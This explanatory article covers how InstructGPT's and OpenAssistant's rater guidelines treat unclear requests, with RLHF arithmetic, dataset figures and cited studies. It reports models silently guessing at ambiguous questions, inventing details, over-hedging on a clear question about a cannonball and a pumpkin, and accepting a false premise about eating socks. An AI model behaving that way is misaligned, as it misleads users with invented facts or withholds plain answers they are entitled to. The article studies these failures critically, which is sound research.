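# How published rater guidelines, from InstructGPT onward, treat unclear requests to AI assistants

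## How rater instructions shape a model's response to an unclear request

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, partly with the help of people who write answers for the model to imitate and choose between answers that models have written. These people are raters (many papers call them labelers or annotators), and their written instructions are the guidelines.

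Some requests leave out information that the right answer depends on. A rater who sees one has to decide whether a good assistant would guess what the user meant or ask. Thousands of these decisions go into training and influence how the assistant later responds to unclear requests.

### From guideline to behavior

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its GPT-3 language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps.

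First, raters wrote demonstrations, or example answers, for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like a given answer to a prompt. The last step used no raters. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on the demonstrations.

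Rater guidelines can affect the assistant through demonstrations and rankings. A rater can write a clarifying question as a demonstration or rank one above a direct answer. A reward model trained only on the rankings then scores responses in place of the rater.

The training rule for the reward model is short. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

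where the two r's are the scores of the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, as Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That model treats σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer, and training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, hardest where the reward model had the order wrong.

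This rule uses only the difference between scores, so the reward model learns whether a clarifying question did better or worse than the response it was compared with, not whether the question is good in itself. When raters disagree, the best-fitting difference is the log odds of their choices. If 80% of raters prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question, that difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 in favor of the direct answer, and the last step of training will then steer the assistant toward answering.

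A sentence in a guideline may not affect how the finished model behaves. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and notes that outsiders can't check whether a company's models match what it told its raters. RLHF is also only one part of training today, alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. But whether to ask for clarification or answer is usually a preference too subtle to check automatically, and RLHF is still the part of training that deals with such preferences.

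### What makes a request unclear

An underspecified prompt is a request that can be read in more than one way or that omits something the right answer depends on, such as a detail or the user's purpose.

Ambiguous wording is the best-studied kind of unclear request. Su and Cardie (2026) give examples in *Knowing but Not Showing*. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers for the United States and Britain. The researchers who built AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, found more than one plausible answer for over half of the real search queries they examined. Sometimes a question is unclear even though no single word is ambiguous. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has a category for expressions that have a clear general meaning but that people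 can apply from different perspectives or at different levels of detail. For instance, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", another of Su and Cardie's examples, could be a continent or a single battlefield.

With a missing detail, the user's meaning is plain but the assistant lacks a fact it needs. "Book a flight to London" is the example in *Value of Information* (2026), by Dong, Hu and colleagues: the request has no budget, no departure time and no word on layovers. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, draws the line by what happens next. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but possibly complete answer, whereas a request without a critical detail has no solution until someone supplies it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) adds that missing details are harder to notice. Competing readings are there in the text, but an absent fact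 leaves no trace, and a model can fill in a value and answer with confidence. Presumably a rater reading that answer can miss the gap just as easily. (Both works keep the word "underspecified" for missing details alone. The boundary is blurry in any case, since Su and Cardie count "Who was the president?" as ambiguous when what it lacks is a year.)

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what users leave out of their requests. It uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, keeping only those in which the researcher rephrased the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Among those 176, the first query lacked scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%, with some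 overlap. Three people are a tiny sample, and the selection favors queries that went wrong, so the figures don't show how common unclear requests are.

Unclear requests are most awkward to handle when their purpose is unstated. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, and takes two more exchanges to work out that they want a short summary for a meeting. Better wording would not have helped, because the manager had not yet decided what they wanted. A clarifying question can fail for the same reason. In milder cases, the user has a purpose but hasn't mentioned it.

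### What an assistant can do about it

In the MasterChef Junior example, the assistant can give the American date without comment, which is a silent guess. It can also give that date and say it took the question to be about the American series, which is a stated assumption. Alternatively, it can give both dates or ask which country the user means. A response can also include more than two answers. The prompt that *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses to train and test models calls for up to five interpretations, each with its own answer.

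Models usually respond to an unclear request by guessing what it means. Su and Cardie put 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, and found that typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked clarifying questions most often, did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Yet when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the same models recognized an ambiguous one 60 to 80% of the time. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers told models to answer in the first test, and many models also called clear questions ambiguous in the second. Su and Cardie attribute the gap to the reward, arguing that if raters favor direct answers, a model learns not to express uncertainty. This explanation fits the results, but they did not train a model to test it.

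Wen and colleagues found much the same in three research agents. When information was removed from a query, the agents most often guessed silently, and an agent that noticed the gap usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four conditions, quality fell further in the runs with a stated assumption than in the runs with a silent guess. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents may well have noticed the gap mainly where it was large, as Wen and colleagues also suggest.

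Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to skip a task when it was very unclear, an option that an assistant lacks. A skipped prompt produces no demonstration and no comparison, so the reward model gets no evidence about the requests where a clarifying question would make the most sense.

### When asking beats guessing

Suppose that 60% of the people who type the MasterChef Junior question mean the American series and 40% mean the British one. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer 0. An assistant that guesses should guess American, which is worth 0.6 on average. An assistant that asks will get the right answer in the end, but asking takes some of the user's time and patience. If that reduces the value to the user by c, asking is worth 1 − c, which is better than guessing when c is below 0.4.

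The 0.4 is the chance that the best guess is wrong. In the general rule that Dong and colleagues give, the value of the information is the expected value of the best action after hearing the user's reply, averaged over the possible replies, minus the expected value of the best action available now. The assistant should ask only if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. The value rises with the stakes. If a right answer is worth 10, as for the medical diagnoses in their experiments, the same 60/40 split justifies any question with a penalty below 4. A question is worth less if the reply may not settle the matter. If it does so only three times in four, the expected value after asking is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the question is worth 0.3 instead of 0.4.

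The calculation also assumes that a wrong guess is final, but users can often correct one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule in conversations where a simulated user can correct a wrong answer. If having to notice and correct the mistake reduces the answer's value by k, guessing has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − k), or 1 − 0.4k, and asking is better only when c is below 0.4k. With k at 0.25, c has to be below 0.1. Stating assumptions helps because it makes a mistake easy to spot, which keeps k low. If the assistant guesses without saying so, the user may never notice the mistake, and the full value is lost. Giving both dates adds a few seconds of reading and is the best option in this example, though it would not work for booking a flight.

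In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score models on the whole dialogue. A model gets 1 point for identifying what the simulated user wanted and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for questions that do not bear on the ambiguity. They found that models with similar accuracy differ a good deal in efficiency.

### What the rater sees

In ordinary comparisons, the rater sees the conversation so far and the candidates for the next reply, but not the turns that would follow. The rater can see a direct answer but not the right answer that a clarifying question would lead to, so one who scores only what is visible may give the question a score near zero. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models ask so few clarifying questions, and that raters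 come to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers".

To see how large the effect could be in the example, suppose that 60% of raters have only the American reading in mind and 40% only the British, and that they compare the American date with a clarifying question. If raters give the question no credit, the American group prefers the date, while the British group chooses at random because it gives neither response any credit. The date then wins 80% of the comparisons, which corresponds to the earlier gap of about 1.4, even though asking is the better policy whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.4.

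Now suppose the guideline instructs raters to credit the question with its eventual value, and c is 0.1, so that the question is worth 0.9. The date still wins 60% of the comparisons, because it is worth 1 to the American group. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so the British group's heavy loss counts no more than the American group's slight inconvenience. The question wins reliably only when raters also set aside their own reading and judge for everyone who might have typed the prompt, comparing the date's average value of 0.6 with the question's 0.9. Real raters are less consistent than this, but the example suggests that a guideline should both give credit for the question and make raters consider readings other than the first that came to mind.

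The reinforcement learning step does not correct this problem. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and ends once the reward model scores the response. Any reward for a clarifying question therefore depends on the rater's judgment of the question itself, not on the good answer it makes possible.

Zhang and colleagues propose showing raters what follows a clarifying question. Each rater answers the question according to their own reading of the request, looks at the model's next reply, and judges whether the exchange produced what they wanted. The method averages these judgments across raters and chooses the direct answer if there is a tie. In the example, the clarifying question satisfies every rater and the American date satisfies only 60%, so the method chooses the question. If all raters shared one reading, the two would tie and it would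 choose the direct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in place of human raters, and it improved the answers of the models they trained.

### Follow-up questions in the definition of helpfulness

The idea that a helpful assistant should sometimes ask questions is older than InstructGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. To be helpful, it should make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless the task is harmful. When it needs more information, "the AI should ask relevant follow-up questions and obtain necessary details". Ideally, it should also redirect ill-informed requests. For example, if someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level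 programming language, it might suggest another approach. An appendix describes the aim more broadly as trying to do what is in people's best interests.

The line about follow-up questions applies to requests with missing details, and the one about redirecting to those with unstated purposes, since the person with the website presumably wants a website and doesn't care about using assembly language. The definition sets no threshold for asking, so it is unclear whether a 60/40 split between two readings "requires" more information, or whether a 95/5 split does. The demand for concision and efficiency favors answering at once.

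It also described a good assistant and was not a guideline for raters. Askell and colleagues say the contractors who compared Anthropic's models had only some simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Those contractors wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they had meant. OpenAI's raters judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

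Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and adopt its three words, "helpful," "honest" and "harmless." In their paragraph on helpfulness, they discuss following instructions and inferring the user's intention from patterns in the prompt, but unlike the 2021 paper, they don't mention follow-up questions. OpenAI's separate instructions to raters do include asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing.

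## InstructGPT, 2022: infer the intent, and ask if the instruction is too confusing

Asking for clarification is one line in a list in OpenAI's instructions to raters. The appendix to the InstructGPT paper has about a page of these instructions, with six examples of helpful behavior, four of which concern unclear requests. In the body of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues also describe what they told raters to do when the raters could not work out what a user wanted.

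### Infer the intent, or skip the prompt

About 80% of the prompts in the comparison data came from customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Customers did not always phrase their prompts as requests. Someone who wanted a story about a frog could ask for one, paste in two frog stories as examples, or write an opening line for the model to continue. In each case, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters "to do their best to infer the intent of the user" and to skip inputs "where the task is very unclear". The sentence with these instructions is in the preprint but not in the main text of the shorter version published at the NeurIPS conference.

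Intent is sometimes easy to infer. The instructions to raters give the example of a prompt that lists several movie reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and ends with a review that has none. The user evidently wants the missing sentiment. It is harder to infer which president a user means, or whether the user is free next weekend, but the rule about inferring intent covers these cases too.

Raters often had little information to work from. Half of the open-ended questions were at most 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a quarter were at most 10. Raters also could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. Earlier in the project, the researchers had asked them to judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output. They still asked raters to infer intent, which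 can take just as much speculation.

The researchers call their target "the inferred user intention", chosen for simplicity. They acknowledge that a rater may misread the user, but this risk is hard to see in their results because their main measure of success was the raters' own preferences. Since nobody asks the user, an answer scores well if the model misreads the prompt in the same way as the rater.

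### The clauses in the published instructions

One example of helpful behavior is "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." Someone who types "How many pounds are in a kilometer?" presumably means a kilogram, so an answer of 2.2 pounds counts as helpful. The answer satisfies the clause whether or not it states that assumption.

The instructions treat false beliefs differently from slips in wording. One of their examples of truthful behavior concerns the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She never did, so a good output refutes the premise. The instructions give "It's not totally clear" as the example of a bad answer. A rater should therefore accept an output that silently fixes a slip in wording but look for one that openly corrects a factual mistake, and has to decide which of the two a strange question contains.

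Another helpful behavior is "being sensitive to internationality", with two examples: "football" *shouldn't* mean American football, and "the president" doesn't *necessarily* mean the US president. The football example replaces one default reading with another, so an assistant can follow it and answer at once. The president example only tells raters not to assume the American reading, and leaves open whether the best output would name a different president, cover several countries or ask which one the user means.

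Under the most detailed clause, which covers missing details, an output should not assume "extraneous extra context" beyond what the user supplied and general facts about the world, unless doing so is "an implied part of the task". For example, if the user pastes in an email and asks for a polite response, the output should not include a line such as "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend." But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the output can invent a context.

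The contrast is a good one because both requests omit about the same amount, and neither says what the email should contain. But the polite reply will go to a real person under the user's name, and the model doesn't know whether the user is free next weekend, so an invented answer could be wrong. The email to Socrates carries no such risk, and someone who asks for it presumably wants the model to invent the content. The clause doesn't give this reasoning and leaves the rater to judge what a task implies. That will often be straightforward, since nearly half of the customer prompts asked for generated text such as stories and advertisements. An advertisement for the user's own product is harder to judge, because the model is expected to invent a slogan but not a discount.

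The clause rules out the made-up excuse but does not specify what to write instead. The output could be a polite reply that commits to nothing, a reply with a blank for the user to fill in, two versions (one accepting and one declining), or a question about whether the user can come. The clause gives no way to rank these options.

Only the remaining clause mentions asking. If an instruction is "too confusing", a helpful output asks for clarification and explains why the instruction is confusing. Requiring an explanation is unusual. A bare "Could you clarify?" is not enough, and the output must also name the two possible readings, for example, or point to the part that makes no sense, which makes the question easier for the user to answer.

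### What sets the threshold for asking

The only threshold is "too confusing", which describes how hard an instruction is to understand, not how many readings it has or whether it leaves out facts. "Who played Annie?" and "Book a flight to London" are both underspecified but easy to understand. One of the paper's sample prompts, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, is "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" A good answer depends on what the user likes and has already read, but the question isn't confusing. Read literally, the clause covers garbled requests, such as the sample prompt that reads only "start with where", but not most of the underspecified prompts an assistant receives.

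Both the clause about asking for clarification and the clause about mis-asked questions can apply to a garbled request. If the rater can work out what the request means, the best output answers it. If not, the best output asks. The choice therefore depends on the rater's own confidence, and a rater who is sure of a reading, even a wrong one, never applies the clause about asking. Two raters with different backgrounds can apply different clauses to the same prompt while both following the instructions.

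The clauses about mis-asked questions and extra context also conflict. Answering what the user meant requires assuming something the user did not write, and the extra-context clause penalizes assumptions unless the task implies them. The conflict is harmless when a user writes "kilometer" but means "kilogram". It matters more for a request like "Rewrite this for my boss". Making the text more formal could count as good inference or as an assumption about a boss the model knows nothing about. A response that covers several readings avoids the choice, but another of the six examples warns against "overly long or rambling answers".

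The threshold also doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be, which matters as much as its probability in a value-of-information calculation. Stakes do appear in the instructions' rules for trading off helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For most tasks, raters should put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They should favor the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice or loan applications.

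These rules don't mention clarifying questions, but they probably help them rank somewhat higher. A question makes few claims, so it is rarely untruthful, while a guess that invents a detail may well be. In a medical conversation, a rater could rank the question above the guess for that reason alone. For a casual request, the exception would often lead the rater to prefer the guess.

For borderline cases, the instructions offer a guiding principle: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", supposing that the assistant was trying to help with the task. Human customer assistants ask questions all the time, so the comparison may make a clarifying question seem normal. But it also puts the rater in the user's place, and a rater who has already settled on a reading has nothing to clarify. (The document had some influence elsewhere: Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling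 Instructions*, names it as a partial source for the rules that the AI company Hugging Face gave its raters.)

### Which instructions the raters worked under

The page in the appendix comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which raters compared finished models. When raters were producing the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The published wording therefore probably favors clarifying questions more than the rules behind InstructGPT's behavior did, because a question gains little from asserting nothing false when raters mainly judge how much each output helped.

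The paper does not include the training instructions. The researchers revised their instructions during the project as they gave raters feedback, changed what they wanted to measure, and found confusing or inconsistent passages. They may have included the clause about confusing instructions from the start, or added it after collecting most of the training data.

The page is also only an excerpt. In the checklist for the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues explain that the full instructions are very long. The supplement links to them in a Google document, which OpenAI describes in its code repository as the instructions that contractors received for the final evaluations. All the clauses above come from the excerpt, so raters could also have been given rules that it omits. It omits at least one, since the researchers mention that they told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning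 a willingness to admit uncertainty.

Raters also received guidance outside the written rules. The researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also lists direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Raters probably asked about a threshold as vague as "too confusing", and the answers may have mattered more than the written clause. OpenAI did not publish those exchanges with the paper. In a voluntary survey, all 19 raters who replied agreed or strongly agreed that it was clear from the instructions what they were supposed to do. Those 19 were about half of the team of roughly 40, and the question was about the work as a whole, but the result suggests that the raters had some shared way of handling the vague parts.

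OpenAI also used the same human feedback to train the updated InstructGPT models that it made the default for its customers in January 2022.

### How common unclear prompts were

Raters labeled prompts as well as outputs, and two of the labels concern unclear requests. The table gives the share of prompts with each label, the size of each set, and the share of prompts that raters wrote themselves.

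| Set of prompts | Number | Written by raters | "Ambiguous" | "Intent unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, training | 12,725 | 89% | 5.1% | not reported |
| Demonstrations, validation | 1,653 | 94% | 6.4% | not reported |
| Reward model, training | 33,207 | 20% | 7.9% | not reported |
| Reward model, validation | 17,887 | 20% | 8.0% | not reported |
| Final test | 3,196 | none | not reported | 7.9% |

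Ouyang and colleagues do not define either label, and the two may not mean the same thing. For example, another of their sample prompts, "Who was the best human who ever lived?", has a clear intent but no agreed answer. The labels changed during the project, so not every prompt received every label. If the percentages held for the full datasets, there would be about 2,600 ambiguous prompts in the reward model's training data and about 650 among the training demonstrations.

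Demonstrations probably have the lower figure because raters wrote most of the prompts, often as an instruction with several worked examples, and a person who writes both the request and the response knows what the request means. If rater-written prompts were equally ambiguous in both training sets, and customer prompts were too, the two training percentages would imply ambiguity rates of about 4.6% for rater-written prompts and 8.7% for customer prompts. The estimate is rough, since it predicts about 5% for the validation demonstrations and the actual figure was 6.4%.

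On that estimate, only about 125 of the 1,430 customer prompts with training demonstrations were ambiguous. Those prompts were the main opportunities to show the model how to answer a real user's unclear request with a clarifying question, and the paper does not report how often raters wrote one. The setting can't have encouraged such questions much, because only 8.4% of customer prompts were chat, and a question doesn't fit as the continuation of a half-written story or a list of baby names.

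### What skips and ties remove from the data

The percentages probably also understate how many of the prompts customers typed were unclear. Every prompt in the reward model's data had a ranking, so the figures exclude prompts that raters skipped because they found them very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many prompts raters skipped for this reason. A total count of skips could include prompts that raters lacked the expertise to evaluate, because the researchers generally told them to skip those too, and the labeling screen had a single Skip button.

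Skipping is a reasonable way to keep random judgments out of the data, since a rater who has no idea what "start with where" means can't usefully rank five answers to it. But it also limits the effect of the clause about asking. A skipped prompt produces no data, so the clause can affect training only through prompts that are confusing enough to justify a question but clear enough that the rater doesn't skip them, and there may be few of these.

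The last step of training, which used no raters, had no such filter. The researchers describe removing duplicates and personal information from its prompts, but not unclear prompts, so some very unclear ones probably remained. The reward model would have scored answers to these based on what it learned from comparisons on clearer prompts, for which a direct answer is more often right. The paper reports no test of how the reward model handled them.

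The researchers encouraged raters to mark two outputs as tied if they seemed similar in quality, then dropped tied pairs from the reward model's training, which removed further evidence. In the MasterChef Junior example, when raters gave a clarifying question no credit, the American date won 80% of comparisons, because the raters with the British series in mind chose at random. If those raters mark ties instead and the researchers drop them, the American date wins every remaining comparison.

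Raters ranked outputs from models, mostly ones trained on the demonstrations, so they could reward a clarifying question only when a model had asked one. The form they filled in for each output had no entry for clarifying questions. It had a yes-or-no entry for "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and a rater could reasonably answer either way for an output that asked what the task was.

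### Whose reading the raters shared

Raters who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Those in a separate group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and, for comparison, cite 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries.

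These figures are averages over all kinds of prompts, so they show little about agreement on unclear ones. If two raters each have a 60% chance of picking one reading of an unclear prompt and a 40% chance of picking the other, they will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which is close to chance. If 8% of prompts were like this, they would lower average agreement by less than two points, from 74.4% on the other prompts to 72.6% overall.

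This kind of disagreement was also mostly invisible in the training data. To save money, the researchers had only one rater label most comparisons. That person's reading of a prompt decided every pair that came from it, and the data didn't show whether another rater would have read the prompt differently. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that collecting several labels per example would help find where raters disagree.

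To test how well reward models predict the choices of new raters, the researchers divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. So the reward model does not depend heavily on who did the rating, at least among raters selected in the same way.

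Candidates for the rating job ranked a set of outputs, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites this cutoff, and the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, as signs that the raters served as an extension of the researchers' judgment. For unclear requests, this is in tension with the rule about inferring intent. Raters were supposed to infer what the user wanted, but the researchers had no way to check that and could only check whether a rater's judgments resembled theirs. A candidate who often read prompts differently from the researchers, even correctly, would have been less likely to get the job.

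The raters' backgrounds may have offset this a little. Most of the 19 survey respondents came from Southeast Asia or the United States, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. A Filipino rater has less reason than an American to assume that "the president" means the US president. But over 96% of the data was in English, and the researchers say the group does not represent everyone who uses the models.

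### Hedging, false premises and invented details

The rule against extra context has the clearest measured result. On tasks such as summarizing, where an output should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Invented details were thus much less common after training, but still frequent. The figures can't show how much the rule contributed, because they compare models rather than instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues do not separate clear prompts from unclear ones.

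InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed unknown factors such as the size of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them. The researchers note that the pumpkin would probably explode. The model treated a clear question as underspecified, but it neither asked for the missing details nor stated an assumption about them.

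The researchers suspect that their own instructions partly caused the hedging. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have favored outputs that hedged, and the reward model may have picked this up. If so, a single line in the guidelines changed how the assistant handled uncertainty in a way the researchers did not want. Hedging may also have earned credit more easily than asking a clarifying question, because a hedge admits doubt and still looks like an answer. But the researchers base their suspicion on a few examples. They did not count how often the model hedged or train a second model under different instructions, and they say that the effect of different instructions needs more study.

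When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The evaluation instructions cover this kind of question, with the example about Hillary Clinton, but the researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained a false premise for the model to learn from. The clause about clarification could easily have had the same problem, since raters skipped the most confusing prompts and could credit a clarifying question only when a model had asked one.

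## OpenAssistant, 2023: ask rather than guess

Volunteers for OpenAssistant wrote and ranked training data for an open alternative to ChatGPT. A volunteer playing the assistant should ask for clarification whenever an answer to an unclear request might be wrong for someone who meant something else. This is a much lower threshold for asking than InstructGPT's "too confusing".

The project started in January 2023 under LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets for AI research. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the project's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced its shutdown that October because the overhead of infrastructure and moderation had become too hard to justify. By then LAION had released the conversations, ratings and guidelines, so outsiders can check far more about OpenAssistant than about InstructGPT.

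### Conversations written by strangers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the first release, to which over 13,500 volunteers contributed. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 91,829 from the user's side and 69,614 from the assistant's, with 461,292 quality ratings. Models generated 8,576 of the messages and people wrote the rest. About 71% of the messages are in English or Spanish, based on the counts in LAION's *OpenAssistant Conversations Dataset (OASST1)*.

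The messages form trees. Each tree starts with a prompt and can branch at every turn, and any path down from the prompt is a possible conversation. Volunteers built the trees one step at a time. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant or the user, label someone else's message, or rank several assistant replies, and then move on to a different tree.

In OpenAssistant, the person who answers an unclear request is usually not the person who wrote it, and can't find out what the writer meant. If the reply is a clarifying question, whoever picks up the next task makes up the user's answer. This works well enough for training because the finished conversation contains an unclear request, a question, a reply and an answer that fits the reply, which a single demonstration can't show. Planning slides from the project's first weeks, LAION's *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*,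 already allow for users who clarify their instructions in a later message or change their minds.

### The rules for writing a reply

LAION's *Guidelines* list dos and don'ts for each task. One of the dos for assistant replies is "Ask for clarification if it's unclear what the user is asking for." One of the don'ts is more precise. When a request is unclear, volunteers should not give a reply that "could run counter to an alternative interpretation", and should instead ask the user to explain further or reword the request. A separate item bans "unfounded assumptions", opinions and incomplete information unless the user specifically requests them.

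The precise version is unusual because it depends on the reply as well as the request. The request must be unclear, and the answer the volunteer has in mind must be one that could fail under another reading of the request.

"When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" meets both conditions. The user could mean the American or the British series, and the American date is wrong for someone who means the British one, so the volunteer should ask. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" meets only one. It is unclear whether the user wants a continent or a battlefield, but the volunteer can answer without asking, because a reply that names Europe as the main theater and mentions Verdun and the Somme is consistent with both readings.

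By the same logic, a reply that gives both MasterChef Junior dates should be acceptable, since it is right whichever series the user means. It is less clear whether a reply may state an assumption and answer on that basis. If the reply begins "Assuming you mean the American series", the British user can see the mismatch but still gets the wrong date, and the only remedy LAION gives is to ask. The ban on unfounded assumptions doesn't resolve this, because it concerns whether an assumption has a basis, not whether the user is told about it.

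### A threshold without probabilities

The word "could" makes this a very cautious rule. Taken literally, it requires a question whenever another reading exists, however unlikely. It resembles a worst-case rule in decision theory, under which one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is asking, since a question causes a small delay at worst, while a guess can produce a wrong answer.

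In the earlier calculation, asking had a value of 0.9 after a penalty of 0.1, while guessing between readings split 60/40 had a value of only 0.6. The rule works well in that case. With a 95/5 split, guessing has a value of 0.95, so a volunteer who strictly follows the rule does slightly worse than one who guesses.

The rule to ask rather than guess is workable only because it is limited to unclear requests, and LAION doesn't define "unclear". Almost any sentence has a far-fetched second meaning, but a sensible volunteer won't call a request unclear for that reason, so volunteers still have to judge how likely each reading is. They also have to think of the alternative reading. "OpenAssistant Conversations" reports that 89.1% of the contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26, and people with similar backgrounds may well settle on the same reading without noticing another.

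The rule about interpretations fits missing details less well. "Book a flight to London" gives no budget or date, but the request is quite clear, and a missing budget isn't really an alternative interpretation. The ban on unfounded assumptions does apply, since a volunteer who picks a price range has invented it. But that item, unlike the one about interpretations, doesn't mention asking, so a volunteer could satisfy it by asking for the budget or by listing flights at several prices.

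LAION's volunteers may ask for personal information only if it is relevant and can't identify the user, and the user may refuse to give it. Country of residence is one of LAION's examples of acceptable information, so a volunteer may ask "Which country are you in?" when a user asks about MasterChef Junior. LAION doesn't explain what the assistant should do if the user refuses. For high-risk topics such as medicine and law, volunteers must warn the user about dangers and about the assistant's own errors. A value-of-information calculation would also favor asking more readily when the stakes are higher, but the guidelines only add warnings.

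### Asking without dodging

Immediately after the item on alternative interpretations, LAION tells volunteers not to "dodge a question, unless it violates a guideline". A clarifying question can be a way of dodging, because a volunteer who doesn't know when MasterChef Junior starts could ask which country the user means just to avoid looking it up. That reply would look the same as a sincere request for clarification.

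The exception is ambiguous because "it" could mean the user's question or the act of answering. If "it" means answering, there is no conflict, since answering an unclear request is against the guidelines when the reply could be wrong under another reading. If "it" means the question, the exception mostly covers requests for things like illegal content, and the MasterChef Junior question doesn't qualify.

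The sensible way to combine the two items is to treat a question as a dodge when the volunteer could have given a reply that works under every reading. Asking which sense of "where" the user means for the First World War would then be a dodge, but asking which MasterChef Junior they mean would not. This would limit when volunteers should ask as well as when they should guess, though LAION doesn't say so explicitly.

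### Which unclear prompts reached the writers

A rule about unclear requests matters only when volunteers see such requests, and LAION discouraged them by telling prompt writers not to write prompts "without a clear request". Reviewers could label such a prompt "Not Appropriate", which LAION defines, for prompts, as lacking a clear request. Kilcher and colleagues explain that moderators looked at messages with this label, and that the system dropped a conversation tree if reviewers' labels showed that its opening prompt was spam or unsuitable. Each opening prompt needed three reviews under the settings in their appendix, though the settings changed during the project.

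The system also filtered prompts that got through, halting a conversation tree if more than 25 volunteers skipped replying to a message in it. A confusing prompt could well be halted this way, but so could a prompt about an obscure area of chemistry.

These filters catch garbled prompts more than ambiguous ones. "Start with where", one of the InstructGPT sample prompts, contains no clear request and would probably have failed review. The request in the MasterChef Junior question is clear, and its writer may never have realized that there were two series. LAION also asked for prompts with varying amounts of context and for questions that people might type into a search engine. Real search queries are often ambiguous, as the AmbigQA dataset showed, so imitations of them may be too. But LAION told prompt writers not to leave typos in, which must have removed some of the mistakes that a good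 assistant has to work around.

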